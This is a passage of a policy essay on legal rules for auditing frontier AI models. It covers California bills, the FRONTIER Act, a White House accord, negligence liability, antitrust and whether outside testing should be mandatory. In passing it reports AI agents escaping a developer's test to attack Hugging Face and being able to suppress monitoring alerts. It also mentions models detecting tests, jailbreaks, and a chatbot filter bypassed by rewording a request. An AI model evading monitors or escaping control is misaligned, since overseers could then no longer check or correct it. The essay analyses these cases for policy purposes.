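Two California bills from 2025 concerned the auditors themselves. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify developers. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

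The FRONTIER Act would replace this patchwork with national rules that vary with a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An independent organisation would have to judge whether a developer's safety measures reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI supported the audits but had not endorsed the whole bill. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

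### The White House accord

The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

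Each company promised four layers of oversight: controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the clause under which evaluators assess whether the controls "are operating as intended". That is a weaker test than the FRONTIER Act's. If the museum intends its chatbot's filter to block only messages containing the word "quiz", an evaluator could truthfully confirm that the filter works as intended, even though visitors who ask for "this week's answer" still get it.

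The accord doesn't name a common auditor or set a single test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they may fill that gap themselves.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Donald Trump called it "morally binding". A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. For example, a state could sue a company for deception if it falsely told customers that an outsider had audited its controls. The accord also leaves open the possibility of turning its four steps into law.

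### When test results end up in court

A record of testing can help or hurt a developer sued for negligence. American courts sometimes ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in 1947: omitting a precaution is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of an accident without it and *L* is the loss if the accident happens.

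Suppose fixing a flaw would cost $2 million and an accident would cost $100 million. If the developer reasonably puts the chance of an accident at 1%, the expected loss is $1 million, and the developer can leave the flaw alone without being negligent. If red-teamers then show that the chance is 10%, the expected loss rises to $10 million, and releasing the same model without the fix becomes negligent because the developer now knows the risk is higher.

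Skipping red-teaming may not protect a developer from liability, because a court can also weigh the cost of testing against the harm it could have helped prevent. If red-teaming would have cost $200,000 and had a good chance of revealing a danger that could cause $10 million in harm, skipping it was careless.

US courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a repair made after an injury to prove that the defendant was negligent. The rule exists so that people won't put off repairs for fear of looking guilty. It doesn't exclude a red-teaming report written before the injury, so a developer that receives a serious report and does nothing is in a particularly weak legal position.

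The law could also make testing a formal defence. SB 813, as introduced, would have given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. This would reward developers for seeking certification, but a certificate from a lenient body would also protect careless ones. The case for such a defence is strongest when a customer misuses a released model. It is weak when a model escapes from the developer's own test, because the developer controlled the conditions and the injured person had nothing to do with the product.

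California's suit against OpenAI concerns an escape of this kind. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Part of the case comes from OpenAI's own disclosures, including the attorney general's figure of 80 incidents. The complaint also cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

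OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem every major developer has found, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) noted that no court had yet ruled on the claims. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be only $200,000 per defendant, so the requests that OpenAI change its practices and give up profits matter far more.

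This suit may lead other developers to disclose less, but staying silent also carries legal risks. Florida sued OpenAI in June over harms from ChatGPT, accusing the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The safest course for a developer is probably to fix the problems its testers find and record the fixes.

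### What rivals may agree on

Antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Sharing attack data or building a common test usually carries little legal risk, because American courts weigh the benefits of such projects against any harm to competition. A 1984 law confirms this approach for joint research. It also limits the damages that participants may have to pay, provided they notify the government of the project. Congress later extended the law to standards organisations.

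Agreeing to delay releases or limit models' abilities is legally much riskier, since it restricts what customers can buy. A safety motive may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, although the association argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. OpenAI's proposal that developers agree not to pass certain perplexity limits could face the same objection. A limit set by government would be easier to defend in court than one the companies negotiated among themselves.

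Regulators have good reason to suspect rivals who cooperate on safety. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research agreement to delay pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. AI developers could similarly misuse a shared standard by agreeing on an easy test or refusing to work with a strict evaluator. They would face less suspicion if outsiders helped write the standard and anyone could read it.

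### Should governments require outside tests?

The main argument for a mandate is that it stops careless developers from gaining an advantage over careful ones. In the two-developer game, going fast earns a developer 1 more than being careful. If regulators catch carelessness with probability *p* and impose a fine of *F*, being careful is the better choice whenever *pF* is greater than 1, even if no customer cares about safety. This matters most for loss of control, where customers have little reason to reward caution. But the fine has to be large. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is probably less than a frontier developer would earn by releasing a major model a week early.

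Joseph Miller, founder of the campaign group PauseAI UK, told CBS News that developers probably won't take strong enough measures unless governments step in. The record of voluntary commitments supports his view, since half the companies that made them to the White House showed no evidence of outside red-teaming. A mandate could also make results comparable, as Los Angeles did for restaurants, by requiring every developer to report on the same risks in the same format.

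Opponents of mandatory testing may object that a legislature could choose a bad test and be slow to replace it. Attackers move to new methods within months, and some models can detect when they are being tested. Developers would then spend their safety budgets on passing an outdated test, and the public would put too much trust in a passing result. This is a strong objection to writing a particular test into law, but a weaker one to requiring an outside evaluation.

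The FRONTIER Act tries to avoid the problem by setting a goal and licensing competing organisations to check whether developers meet it. Fathom (2026), which has long promoted this approach, argues that verifiers could improve their methods, while the government could revoke the licence of any whose work failed in practice. Competition could also lead developers to look for the most lenient verifier, so the approach depends heavily on how quickly the government can spot lenient verifiers.

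Waiting for accidents would be too slow a way to tell good verifiers from lenient ones. Suppose each of a good verifier's clients has a 1% chance of a catastrophe in a year, and each of a lenient verifier's clients has a 2% chance. With ten clients each, the good verifier has about a 90% chance of a year without a catastrophe (0.99¹⁰), and the lenient one about 82% (0.98¹⁰). In most years, neither would have a catastrophe, so their records would look the same. Fathom itself wants the bill to give the government more ways to make companies close gaps early, not only when a catastrophe is imminent.

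A mandate could also discourage candour. Staff may write less down if a regulator or a plaintiff will read it, and a duty to publish results gives companies a reason not to test unless the law also requires testing. Aviation offers a partial solution. NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally imposes no penalty for an unintentional violation that the pilot reports within ten days. AI developers could get similar protection for near misses they report promptly. The protection shouldn't cover incidents that harm third parties, because the victims would lose their best evidence.

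The case for requiring outside evaluation is stronger than the case against it, provided that the law leaves the choice of tests to people who can change them quickly. The requirement would work better if the law also protected people who test models without an invitation. If a student jailbreaks a model a week after a licensed verifier approved its safeguards, the government has a reason to re-examine that verifier without waiting for a catastrophe.
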